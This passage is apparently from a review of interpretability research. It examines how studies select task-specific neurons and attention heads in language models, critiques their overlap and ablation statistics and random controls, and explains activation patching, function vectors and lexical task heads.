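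## Deleting task-selective neurons in large language models

The skill-neuron experiments look for neurons that predict the answer within one task. Other studies compare tasks by selecting the neurons that are most active or most important on each one and measuring how much the selections overlap. They then disable one task's neurons while the model does another task. If overlap reflects shared behaviour, this should reduce performance on tasks whose neurons overlap heavily with the disabled ones and have little effect on the rest.

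### Overlap across 46 tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, deleted task-selective neurons in six models of between 24 and 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks. They wanted to know whether language models have separate networks, as the human brain does, for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and reasoning about other people. Eight of the tasks are about language, 20 are formal (arithmetic, logic and code), nine are physical and nine are social.

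Each task consists of pairs of inputs that differ slightly but need different answers. "The keys on the table" continues with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". For each neuron, they calculated

attribution = (activation on the original input − activation on the altered input) × gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the model's preference for the original answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and the gradient is 0.2. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, so replacing the 3 with a 1 should weaken the preference for "are" by about 0.4. This method, called attribution patching, estimates the effect of every neuron at once instead of testing them individually. A neuron with the same activation on both inputs scores zero, even if that activation is high.

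They scored the neurons at the last token before the answer, added up each neuron's scores over a task's examples, and kept the top 0.1% (between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). The average Jaccard overlap between two tasks' sets of neurons was 12.9% when the tasks were in the same domain and 3.0% when they were in different domains.

Two random selections of this size would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains overlap about 60 times as much as expected by chance. The uneven spread of neurons over layers can't account for this, because chance overlap would still be only 0.5% if every selected neuron came from the same tenth of the network. A Jaccard overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their selected neurons, compared with about 6% for tasks in different domains. Han and colleagues correctly describe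 the domains as having largely distinct neurons, but most pairs of tasks within a domain also have largely distinct neurons.

Near-duplicate tasks may also raise the average overlap within domains. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these", and eight of the formal tasks involve adding or multiplying two or three numbers, in digits or in words. However, overlap was relatively high between less similar tasks in the same domain, such as arithmetic and code.

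### From overlap to damage

Han and colleagues paired each of 46 source tasks with each of the other 45 as a target, giving 2,070 pairs. For each pair, they intervened on the source task's neurons while the model did the target task. They call this ablation, but in the main experiment they replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the target task's altered input, rather than switching the neuron off. If the target input is "132 − 129 =", the selected neurons get their activations from "130 − 129 =", while the rest of the network starts from the original sum.

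Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't. The results by domain were:

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
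| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language neurons were the most selective. Disturbing them lowered scores by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in other domains. The evidence for separate social neurons is much weaker, as the corresponding drops of 7.9 and 2.0 points were not significantly different.

In these averages, overlap predicts damage very well. The eight overlaps and the eight drops in accuracy rank in almost the same order, and only the within-domain figures for language and physical reasoning swap places. But eight averages are a small sample, and Han and colleagues don't report the correlation across individual pairs of tasks. Jaccard overlap also can't capture the direction of damage, because it is the same whichever task's neurons are deleted. Deleting neurons from other domains lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly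 twice the drop that deleting social neurons caused elsewhere.

Some of the agreement between overlap and damage follows from how the neurons were chosen. If A is the set of neurons selected on the source task, the estimated effect of replacing them during the target task is

Σ (attribution of neuron i on the target task), summed over the neurons in A

Any neuron also selected for the target task has, by definition, one of the largest attributions on that task, so more overlap adds more large terms to the sum. The experiment is a good check that the estimates are accurate, but it provides little evidence about the kind of overlap Su and colleagues measured, because a neuron can have a positive activation without affecting the answer.

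The damage also depends on what replaces the neurons' activations. In Qwen2.5-32B, swapping in activations from the altered input lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 19.6 points, while setting the same neurons to their averages lowered it by 6.2 and setting them to zero by 8.5. Accuracy on social tasks fell by 5.6, 1.9 and 1.5 points respectively. Han and colleagues expected this, because activations from the altered input point the model towards the wrong answer. All three methods did more damage within the domain than across domains, so the qualitative result is robust, but treating the 20-point drop as the effect of removing language neurons would overestimate that effect by a factor of two or three.

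### Similar wording and similar answers

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings, so overlap might reflect vocabulary or subject matter instead of reasoning.

To check this, Han and colleagues automatically sorted the tasks into four groups, once by neuron overlap and separately by measures of prompt similarity. They scored how well each grouping matched the four domains with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match. Neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best measure of prompt similarity, which used a network trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, scored 0.39. Counting shared words scored 0.12, and comparing Qwen's own input vectors scored 0.04.

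Neuron overlap therefore contains information about the domains that the wording doesn't, but a second test suggests that this extra information may be fairly limited. The test measured how much more two tasks overlap when they are in the same domain, holding prompt similarity constant. The difference was between 0.38 and 0.47 standard deviations with the three simpler measures of similarity. With the sentence network it was only 0.14, which is statistically significant but not very large. The right figure is hard to determine because tasks that need the same reasoning will usually have similar meanings, so a strict control for meaning may remove some of the effect of interest.

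These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. Han and colleagues select neurons at the last token before the answer, based on their effect on it. All the arithmetic tasks and many of the code tasks end in a number, so some of the shared neurons might only help to write numbers. One way to test this would be to pose sums as multiple-choice questions and check whether they still share neurons with ordinary arithmetic.

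The other control was GPT-2, a small older model that can do most of the language tasks but fails at the rest. It got both inputs of a pair right 77% of the time for language, but only 3% for formal, 5% for physical and 9% for social tasks. Guessing would give 25%. In those three domains, GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both inputs. Under the same procedure, its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6. The researchers conclude that the division into domains appears only when a model can do the tasks.

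This is useful evidence against the idea that the datasets alone produce the pattern, but it is weaker than they suggest. They describe the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude smaller than in the large models, but by their own effect-size measure it was 0.37, roughly half the lowest value for a large model (0.68). GPT-2 is also a noisy comparison. The top 0.1% of its 36,864 neurons is only 37, and if the model barely distinguishes the two inputs, there is little for the attribution scores to measure.

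### The most active neurons

In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) selected neurons by activation, without estimating their effect. They wanted to run models on small devices by loading only the neurons that a task needs. In Llama 3.2 3B, they ranked the neurons in each layer by absolute activation and kept the top 40%.

They report an overlap of 58.6% to 69.5% between batches of prompts for the same task and 24% to 26% between different tasks (question answering, summarisation and translation). They take the lower overlap between tasks as proof that each task activates its own set of neurons.

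The paper doesn't give a formula for overlap, and the interpretation of its results depends on which one it used. If overlap is the Jaccard index, two random sets that each contain 40% of the neurons would overlap by 0.4 / 1.6 = 25%, which is exactly the figure for different tasks. If overlap is the share of one set that is also in the other, random sets would overlap by 40%, and different tasks would overlap less than that.

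Neither reading fits another result in the same paper. Kabakibo and colleagues report an overlap of 68% to 72% between tasks, with about 60% common to all three, for what appears to be the same top 40%. They use this as evidence for a core of general-purpose neurons. A different overlap formula wouldn't explain the discrepancy, since a one-sided overlap of 70% corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 54%.

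A possible explanation is that the lower figures exclude the neurons selected for all three tasks. Of every 100 neurons selected for one task, about 70 are also selected for a second, and about 60 are selected for all three. Removing those 60 leaves 40, of which ten, or 25%, are shared with the second task. The paper doesn't describe this step, so this is only a guess. If it is right, the overlap between tasks is low partly because shared neurons were removed, and it would still be close to the 21% or so expected by chance for sets of the remaining size.

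The higher figures look more informative, and they suggest that the most active neurons are hardly specific to a task. These neurons overlapped by 68% to 72% between different tasks, at least as much as between batches from the same task. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the same-task batches had only ten prompts, while the comparison between tasks used 100, and small batches give noisier rankings. Repeating the comparison with equal batch sizes would settle whether the overlap is as high between tasks as within them.

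Kabakibo and colleagues did include a random control when they left neurons out. They combined their selection with an existing method that computes only the most active neurons for each prompt. When they loaded 70% of the neurons, Llama 3.2 3B answered 11.6% of questions on a standard test exactly right with neurons chosen by activation and 0.3% with neurons chosen at random. The gap was much smaller in Qwen2.5-3B, at 35.7% against 29.7%. Highly active neurons are clearly worth keeping, but they may not be specific to a task. To show that they are, one would have to load the translation neurons and test question answering.

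*Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* found that the most active neurons in Qwen2.5-3B differ somewhat by subject, most clearly in layer 25. The study also amplified each subject's neurons while the model answered exam questions in 14 subjects, multiplying the 100 most active in a layer by 1.5 and the next 400 by 1.2. Doing this in all 36 layers lowered accuracy from 31.6% to 29.4%. Doing it only in the 21 layers where it had helped on separate questions raised accuracy to 32.9%, with chemistry gaining 5.3 points and philosophy losing 5.0. The most useful single layer was layer 18, so the layer where overlap best separates the subjects isn't necessarily the best place to intervene. The study didn't amplify random neurons or another subject's neurons for comparison, so the small gain may have little to do with the subject.

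### Overlap in an untrained network

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) compared overlap in a trained model with overlap in an untrained copy. They scored each neuron in Mistral 7B by the ratio of its activity on one kind of text, such as biology or legal opinions, to its activity on a broad collection of text. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, presumably by mistake.) They measured overlap with the one-sided score.

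They then repeated the selection in a copy of Mistral 7B with random weights, and the overall pattern of high and low overlaps was quite similar. Training mainly lowered the overlap between different kinds of text, while related kinds, such as medical abstracts and full medical papers, kept or increased their overlap. They found much the same in an image classifier.

They see this as evidence that random networks already contain useful structure, which training refines. A simpler explanation is that related texts contain many of the same words. Even in an untrained network, the same word always starts from the same random vector, so it tends to activate the same neurons. An overlap map can therefore look sensible, with biology next to medicine, even when the network can't perform any task.

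This makes an untrained copy a very good control for wording, because it has the same architecture and reads the same prompts. Only the overlap beyond the untrained level can reflect something learned. Ideally the comparison would average over several randomly initialised copies, but Pochinkov and colleagues used only one. Nobody seems to have run this comparison for the soft prompts of Su and colleagues, though it would take little compute.

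For each kind of text, Pochinkov and colleagues also deleted enough of its neurons from the trained model to lower next-word accuracy on that text by about 20%. The damage often spread in plausible ways. For instance, deleting the neurons for medical abstracts lowered scores on exam questions about medicine and genetics.

The damage sometimes spread in unexpected ways. Deleting the neurons for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament debates to 44% of its normal level, while deleting the neurons for the debates themselves reduced it only to 78%. Deleting the debate neurons left accuracy on philosophy papers at 98% of normal. Part of this asymmetry may come from the sizes of the sets, since deleting a larger set will tend to do more collateral damage, whatever the neurons are for. Neurons were deleted to reach a fixed level of damage, so some kinds of text lost many more than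 others, and the share removed varied widely around an average of 3.4%.

The exam results also need some caution. Deleting the code neurons raised the abstract algebra score to 118% of normal, but that is probably only five more correct answers, which is weak evidence that code neurons interfere with algebra. All the published percentages for that subject are multiples of 1/28, so the model probably gets 28 questions right with no neurons deleted.

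### Selection by activation and selection by effect

In *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?* (2024), Song, He and colleagues made an early direct comparison of the two ways of choosing neurons. They used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and eight tasks, including sentiment, emotion and topic classification.

Their activation-based method was LAPE (language activation probability entropy), which other researchers had designed to find neurons specific to a language. If a neuron is active on a fraction rₖ of the inputs for language or task k, the fractions are first rescaled to add up to 1, giving Pₖ = rₖ / (r₁ + r₂ + …). The score is then their entropy:

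LAPE = −(P₁ log P₁ + P₂ log P₂ + …)

A low score means the neuron fires mainly for one task. With three tasks, a neuron that fires on 60% of inputs for one task and 2% for each of the others scores 0.28, while one that fires equally often for all three tasks scores 1.10. The score doesn't measure whether the output depends on the neuron.

The effect-based methods used gradients. One summed them over all the tokens in the prompt. The other, their own, used only the special tokens that mark the boundaries between instructions, examples and answers. They had found that adding noise at these tokens disrupted the answers most. Each method selected 5% of the neurons, or 17,613, and they multiplied those neurons' activations by 0 or 0.05.

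| Neurons suppressed | Average accuracy on the task they were chosen for | Average accuracy on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Random | 55.3% | 54.2% |
| LAPE | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| Gradients at all tokens | 36.1% | 39.8% |
| Gradients at special tokens | 13.8% | 26.8% |

Suppressing the neurons chosen by LAPE damaged other tasks more than the task they were chosen for, so neurons that fired mainly on one task evidently weren't needed mainly for that task. The gradient methods were more selective, but suppressing the neurons they chose still cut accuracy on other tasks by more than half, so "task-specific" overstates how selective those neurons are. For three of the eight tasks, suppressing the task's neurons hurt a different task most. Suppressing the neurons for recognising cause and effect reduced accuracy to 66% of normal on that task and to 20% of normal on topic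 classification.

The special-token neurons also probably have little to do with the content of a task. Accuracy on sentiment classification fell to 3.3% when the neurons for that task were suppressed. The task has only two possible answers, so a model that still answered but could not judge sentiment would be right about half the time. The model had stopped giving either answer. In an example with a topic question, it wrote about fuel costs instead of naming a category. Its text stayed fluent, and its ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed. The suppressed neurons may well signal that an answer is due and what form it should take.

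A more recent comparison, on models that take both images and text, more clearly favours selecting neurons by their effect. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) introduce HONES, which first finds the attention heads that matter for a task, then scores each neuron by how much its contribution towards the correct answer falls when those heads are disrupted. The table gives the average relative loss in performance over four tasks after masking the top 1% of neurons.

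| Neurons masked | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| By a version of LAPE | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| By how often they fire | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| By average activation | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| By estimated effect (HONES) | 18.4% | 21.9% |

(On text recognition, one of the four tasks, all three activation-based methods have exactly the same scores in both models. This is probably a copying error, but leaving that task out doesn't change the conclusion.)

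Activation is of some use as a guide, since deleting neurons with high average activation did several times more damage than deleting random ones. Some estimates of a neuron's effect are also unreliable. On questions about images, deleting neurons chosen only by their direct contribution to the answer reduced Qwen's performance by 9.8%, compared with 22.1% for neurons chosen by average activation.

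The same study reports that deleting neurons important to two or more tasks usually did more damage than deleting those important to only one. That would be evidence against the idea that each task has its own neurons. But the comparison favours the shared neurons because, for each task, it compares a single group of task-specific neurons with the most damaging of several shared groups. The groups may also have differed in size.

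### Neurons specific to a language

Languages are a favourable case for selecting neurons by activation, because thousands of neurons each fire mainly for one language, and earlier researchers had used these neurons to make a model switch languages. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such neurons also help a model do tasks in that language.

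They trained Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo on tasks in English and tested them in languages such as Hindi, Urdu and Vietnamese. During testing, they set the target language's neurons to values typical of that language. With neurons chosen by LAPE, this raised Llama's best inference score from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu, but lowered it in Vietnamese. Question answering showed a few larger gains, but scores dropped severely in other settings, so the method had no consistent benefit.

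Training only the language-specific neurons didn't help either. Llama's accuracy on the inference task stayed within half a point of the original, and training randomly chosen neurons gave similar results. This comparison is limited because both versions also trained the attention layers, which probably accounted for most of the effect of training.

Mondal and colleagues also set the neurons to zero. This made the models much worse at predicting text in the language, but the researchers say that task performance didn't fall to match. Their results support this for inference, where Llama's accuracy in Hindi fell only from 75.0% to 74.4%, but not for question answering with the LAPE neurons, where exact answers fell from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. Deleting the same neurons can therefore have very different effects depending on which behaviour is measured. The two tasks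 probably differ here because question answering requires the model to write in the language, while inference only requires it to choose a label.

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used LAPE to select neurons for Hindi in its usual script and again for the same sentences in Latin letters, and the two selections had little in common. Across languages, the Jaccard overlap between native and Latin-script versions in Llama 3.2 1B was mostly below 0.3. The Latin-script selections also had almost no overlap with English. Larger models that could translate the Latin-script text reasonably well showed the same pattern. Two prompts with identical content can therefore have low overlap just because they are written in different scripts.

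Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the selections much less, with overlap often above 0.7 for languages that have their own script. Verma and colleagues then set two groups of neurons to zero: those selected for both normal and shuffled text, and those selected only for normal text. The table gives perplexity divided by its normal value, so 1 means no change and higher values mean worse predictions.

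| Language | Neurons set to zero | Selected neurons | Matched random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Selected for both kinds of text | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| English | Selected for normal text only | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Hindi | Selected for both kinds of text | 2.79 | 1.06 |
| Hindi | Selected for normal text only | 1.08 | 0.95 |

The shared neurons mattered most, particularly in Hindi, while the ones that responded only to normal word order were largely redundant. This is evidence against the assumption that the most selective neurons are the most important. However, these neurons are shared only between two versions of the same language, and they are still selective for that language over others.

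Verma and colleagues conclude more broadly that neurons less affected by changes in the surface of the text are more important. Their experiment on scripts doesn't fit this well. Setting the neurons shared by both scripts to their averages for the other language changed perplexity by only about 5%. Doing the same to the neurons selected for only the native script raised perplexity by 50% in English and lowered it by 69% in Hindi. In the Hindi case, the model had switched to writing English, so the lower perplexity wasn't an improvement. Whether shared or selective neurons matter more therefore seems to depend on what the two conditions have in common and on how the researcher disturbs the neurons.

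### Matched random deletions

These results mean little unless we also know what happens when a researcher removes other neurons. If deleting 5% of a model's neurons lowers accuracy on a task by 20 points, deleting any other 5% might lower it just as much. In the study by Song and colleagues, deleting an arbitrary 5% lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, so the damage they found clearly depended on which neurons they chose.

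The random set should match more than the number of selected neurons. Song and colleagues drew their random neurons from the whole network, while their own method selected neurons mostly in layers 5 to 11 and LAPE selected them mostly in the top layers. Some layers are much more sensitive than others, so part of the difference between the methods could be due to the layers. The random set should have the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set. It should also match how often and how strongly the selected neurons fire, because setting a neuron to zero does nothing if it was already at zero. In a model where most neurons are inactive, deleting an unmatched random set does nearly no harm, so almost any set of active neurons will look important by comparison.

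The control should also cover the other tasks. A simple measure of specificity is

(own-task damage − random damage to that task) − (other-task damage − random damage to those tasks)

For the special-token neurons, this is (43.0 − 1.5) − (30.0 − 2.6) = 14.1 points. For the LAPE neurons it is −5.9 points, even though deleting them hurt performance on their own task nearly ten times as much as deleting random neurons did.

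Han and colleagues report no random deletions, but their design contains a control that is in some ways stricter. Within a model, every deleted set has the same number of neurons, all of which strongly affect some task. When deleting neurons that matter for arithmetic barely affects grammar, the damage to grammar from deleting grammar neurons can't be due to those neurons being important in general. The design can't show whether the 2.5-point loss across domains is more than deleting random neurons would cause. If it is, the domains share some machinery. Deleting a random 0.1% of the neurons would probably do almost nothing, in which case the cross-domain damage is small but real.

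One random set isn't enough either, because removing matched random neurons in the shuffling experiment changed perplexity by between −5% and +6%. The 8% rise from Hindi neurons selected only for normal text is barely outside that range, and so is the 12% rise from the shared neurons in English. The 179% rise from the shared Hindi neurons is far too large to be noise. For the smaller effects, a researcher would need to draw perhaps a hundred matched sets and report how many raise perplexity as much as the selected neurons when removed.

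## Moving activations from one prompt to another

Deleting neurons can show that a model needs them for a task, but not that a prompt works by activating them. Activation patching tests this more directly. A researcher records activations under a prompt that works, copies them into a run with a prompt that doesn't, and checks whether the model now does the task. If it does, those activations can produce the behaviour without the original prompt.

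### A patching experiment, step by step

Take the film review "No reason to watch it." and two prompts, "The film was ___." and "This text is about ___." Under the sentiment prompt, RoBERTa should prefer "terrible" to "great". Under the topic prompt, it should have little preference between those two words. The experiment then goes as follows:

1. Run the model with the sentiment prompt and save the chosen neurons' activations at the mask position.
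2. Run it with the topic prompt and measure how strongly it prefers "terrible" to "great".
3. Repeat the topic run, but overwrite the chosen neurons' activations with the saved ones, and measure the preference again.
4. Calculate how much of the sentiment prompt's effect has returned.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with activations saved from a different task, such as naming the language of the text.

For step 4,

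recovery = (patched − topic) / (sentiment − topic)

where each term is the preference for "terrible" in that run. If the preference is 4 with the sentiment prompt, 0.5 with the topic prompt and 3.3 after patching, the recovery is 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. If activations from the language task raise it only to 0.9, they recover 0.11, so most of the effect is specific to sentiment.

The saved activations might contain the answer rather than the task. If they just make "terrible" more likely, the patch would succeed without making the model judge the review. To rule this out, the researcher can save activations from a positive review, such as "I loved every minute.", and insert them while the model reads the negative one. The model should then answer "terrible" if the activations carry the task and "great" if they carry the answer. Averaging the saved activations over many reviews serves the same purpose.

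Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend measuring preference as a difference in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a word's probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so equal changes in logits can look very different when measured as probabilities. Logit differences can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model may lower the score of a wrong answer that had scored highly, which looks like recovery. Checking each word's score separately can reveal this.

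### Sufficiency and necessity

Copying activations from the working run into the failing run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the working run's own activations were necessary for it. Han and colleagues tested necessity by replacing neurons' activations with those from an altered input.

The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, which determines the answer, and the researcher patches only A:

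| What C needs | Sufficiency test on A | Necessity test on A |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Behaviour doesn't return | Behaviour breaks |
| Either A or B | Behaviour returns | Behaviour survives |

A researcher who ran only one of the tests would miss A in one of these networks. The sufficiency test is better when neurons are redundant, so that either A or B is enough.

A sufficiency test can also succeed just because the patched component is near the output. Such a component receives the results of all the earlier layers, so patching it may restore the answer even if much earlier layers identified the task. For example, copying the residual stream after the last layer reproduces the source prompt's output exactly, whatever the two prompts are.

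Patching also finds only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, swapping "The Colosseum is in" for "The Louvre is in" identifies components that deal with the landmark, but not those that respond to any question about a location. The film experiment would likewise miss neurons that are needed to fill a blank in both prompts.

### Function vectors

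Much of the patching work on prompts targets attention heads (the separate units in an attention block) instead of neurons. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that carry information about a task from worked examples to the point where the model answers.

They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, prompts containing worked examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites. For each task, they averaged every head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task, and inserted one head's average at a time:

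effect of a head = P(right answer with the head patched) − P(right answer without patching)

Ten heads had the largest average effect across tasks. Todd and colleagues added up these heads' average outputs for a task and called the sum its function vector. Adding the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model gave the following accuracies, averaged over six tasks:

| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
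|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures include only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

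This is strong evidence that an internal state can produce a task behaviour, because a prompt without examples doesn't specify the task. But the state doesn't carry everything the examples provide, since GPT-J still failed on more than 40% of the questions it could answer when given the examples.

### Instructions and worked examples

If a task has one internal state that any good prompt activates, an instruction should produce the same function vector as a set of examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 50 simple tasks in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They replaced the examples with short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city", and replaced the shuffled examples with text of similar length and probability that didn't describe the task.

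The method also worked for instructions. In the best models, the new vectors raised accuracy without a prompt from below 20% to above 50%, but most came from different heads. The two kinds of prompt shared seven of their 20 most important heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average. Four is about ten times that, but the Jaccard overlap is low, at 4/36, or 0.11.

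Davidson and colleagues then built mixed vectors, using heads chosen with one kind of prompt and activations recorded under the other. Accuracy always fell, but usually by less when the heads came from instructions and the activations from examples. Vectors from unrelated heads did no better than using no vector. The two kinds of prompt therefore seem to engage partly shared mechanisms, with an asymmetry that a symmetric overlap score would miss.

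Adding both vectors generally helped more than adding one, possibly because they carry different information. But in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from making a larger change to the activations.

One result supports the hypothesis of Su and colleagues that prompts activate abilities a model already has. Instruction vectors from instruction-tuned models substantially raised the accuracy of three of the corresponding base models, which had only had pretraining, almost to the level of the tuned versions. The base models could evidently do these tasks, though their own instruction vectors were less effective. In the Llama 3.2 models, the tuned versions' vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

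Davidson and colleagues concede that they "cannot conclusively prove the negative", because there could be a shared task representation that function vectors don't capture.

### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found something closer to a common representation. They wanted to explain why a model's accuracy depends so much on how a prompt is worded. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B was about four times as accurate at giving opposites with some prompts as with others. They studied 17 simple tasks in 13 models, but most of the results they emphasise come from the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B.

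They converted each attention head's output into a ranking of vocabulary items and noticed that some heads rank words describing the task highly. When the model reads "The capital city of Japan is", head 25 in layer 16 ranks "cities", "towns" and the Chinese word for "city" highly. To find such heads systematically, they wrote a list of descriptive words for each task. A head counts as a lexical task head for a style of prompt if at least one of its top ten items is on the list for at least 10% of the prompts that the model answered correctly.

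On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were shared between instructions and worked examples. The paper describes this only as a percentage of overlapping heads. If the two sets are the same size and 73% of each is also in the other, the Jaccard overlap is 0.57.

Repeated wording can't easily explain why instructions and examples share heads. A head could copy the word "city" from an instruction about capitals, but not from "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which doesn't contain it. The heads might still represent the kind of answer (a city) rather than the task (naming a capital). This seems less likely for opposites, where the heads produce words that describe the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse".

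Similar tasks also share many of these heads, but the heads' outputs differ. For example, the head that produces "cities" when the question is about capitals produces "companies" when the question is who makes a product. Counting shared heads would therefore make the two tasks look more alike than they are. Comparing activation patterns has the same problem when the same neurons fire at different strengths.

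### Patching lexical task heads

To test whether the heads do the same job under both styles, Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts for a task. They multiplied the averages by a scaling factor and inserted them while the model read a prompt with no task, such as "Japan:". They used only prompts that the model had answered wrongly, so accuracy started at zero and a disturbance could only raise it. It is therefore important that they also ran a control, in which they patched the same heads with activations from a related task, using prompts such as "The currency used in Japan is".

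Activations from examples and from differently worded instructions had similar effects, while those from the related task didn't have the same effect. This supports the claim that the shared heads carry a common task signal. It is much better evidence than the 73% figure because the control shows that what the heads produce matters, as well as which heads they are. However, patching recovered anywhere from about 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. For three two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country a park is in, it recovered 12% to 50%.

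The lexical task heads appear to influence the answer through other heads, which Yang and colleagues call retrieval heads because their outputs decode to the answer. As the researchers scaled up the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads produced the right answer, and each contributed more to that answer's score.

In a test on code, scaling the "Python" heads by a moderate factor made the model switch from JavaScript to Python in 90% of cases. A small factor did nothing, and a large one made the model repeat the word "Python". So the heads can control which programming language the model uses, but the experiment doesn't show that they do so at their ordinary strength.

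A neuron overlap rate leaves out attention heads, so it would not measure any of this directly. The heads can affect which neurons fire in later layers, but an instruction and a set of examples could depend on the same heads and still have low neuron overlap.

### Weak and competing task signals

Yang and colleagues propose that many prompts fail because they activate the right heads too weakly. Prompts the model answered correctly activated more of a task's lexical heads, and more strongly, than prompts it answered wrongly. When the researchers added worked examples, accuracy also rose with the number or strength of active heads in 14 of the 17 tasks. These are correlations, and adding examples changes many other things in the model. The causal evidence is that inserting scaled-up activations from successful prompts into failing ones corrected some of the answers.

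A prompt may also activate a competing task. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended task is to name the producer, but North Korea is both the missile's producer and its country. The model answers "America" instead of "Dodge". Ambiguous prompts like this one activated fewer heads for producers and more for countries than clearer prompts did.

A second example used lists of numbers. When the prompt contained [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, the model picked the even number from new lists 94% of the time. Reversing the second list to [4, 3] reduced its accuracy to 0%. But "pick the first number" fits the reversed prompt just as well as "pick the even number", so this is hardly a failure by the model. It does show that the model can strongly favour one reading of an ambiguous prompt. The evidence about competing heads is still only correlational. A direct test would be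 to suppress the heads for countries and check whether the model then answers "Dodge".

### Similar activity and causal effect

The lexical task heads are largely different from the function-vector heads in the same model, which helps reconcile the 73% with the low overlap that Davidson and colleagues found. Lexical task heads are chosen because they name the task, which favours heads that respond to it in any format, while function-vector heads are chosen for their effect on the answer and can be specific to one format.

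Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared these two kinds of selection more directly in four Llama and Qwen models. They posed tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. One method chose the heads whose outputs were most similar across prompts for the same task, regardless of format. The other chose heads by patching. The top 20 heads from each method had at most four in common in any model, and none in Llama 3.1 70B.

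They then patched activations from open questions into multiple-choice ones, and this again identified the function-vector heads rather than the heads with similar outputs. So the heads whose activity best reveals the task across formats were mostly not the ones that start the task. This finding concerns heads rather than neurons, but it is a clear reason not to treat similar activity as a sign of causal importance.

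The heads with similar outputs seem to strengthen a task already in the prompt without being able to start one. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and asked for a response to "salty". Adding the sum of these heads' outputs for opposites made "sweet" more likely by 49 percentage points when the outputs came from open English questions, and by 35 points when they came from multiple-choice ones. A function vector from open English questions added 56 points, but one from multiple-choice questions mainly made the model produce an opening bracket, as if it were about to choose an option. When the prompt didn't already contain the task, the similar heads had almost no effect.

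### Chain-of-thought prompts

In *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*, Rai and Yao (2024) used feed-forward neurons to explain why some chain-of-thought prompts, which contain worked solutions with their reasoning steps, work better than others. For each neuron in Llama 2 7B, they looked up the words that the neuron's value makes more likely and asked GPT-4 whether those words expressed concepts such as addition or logical connection. This gave them 113 "reasoning neurons".

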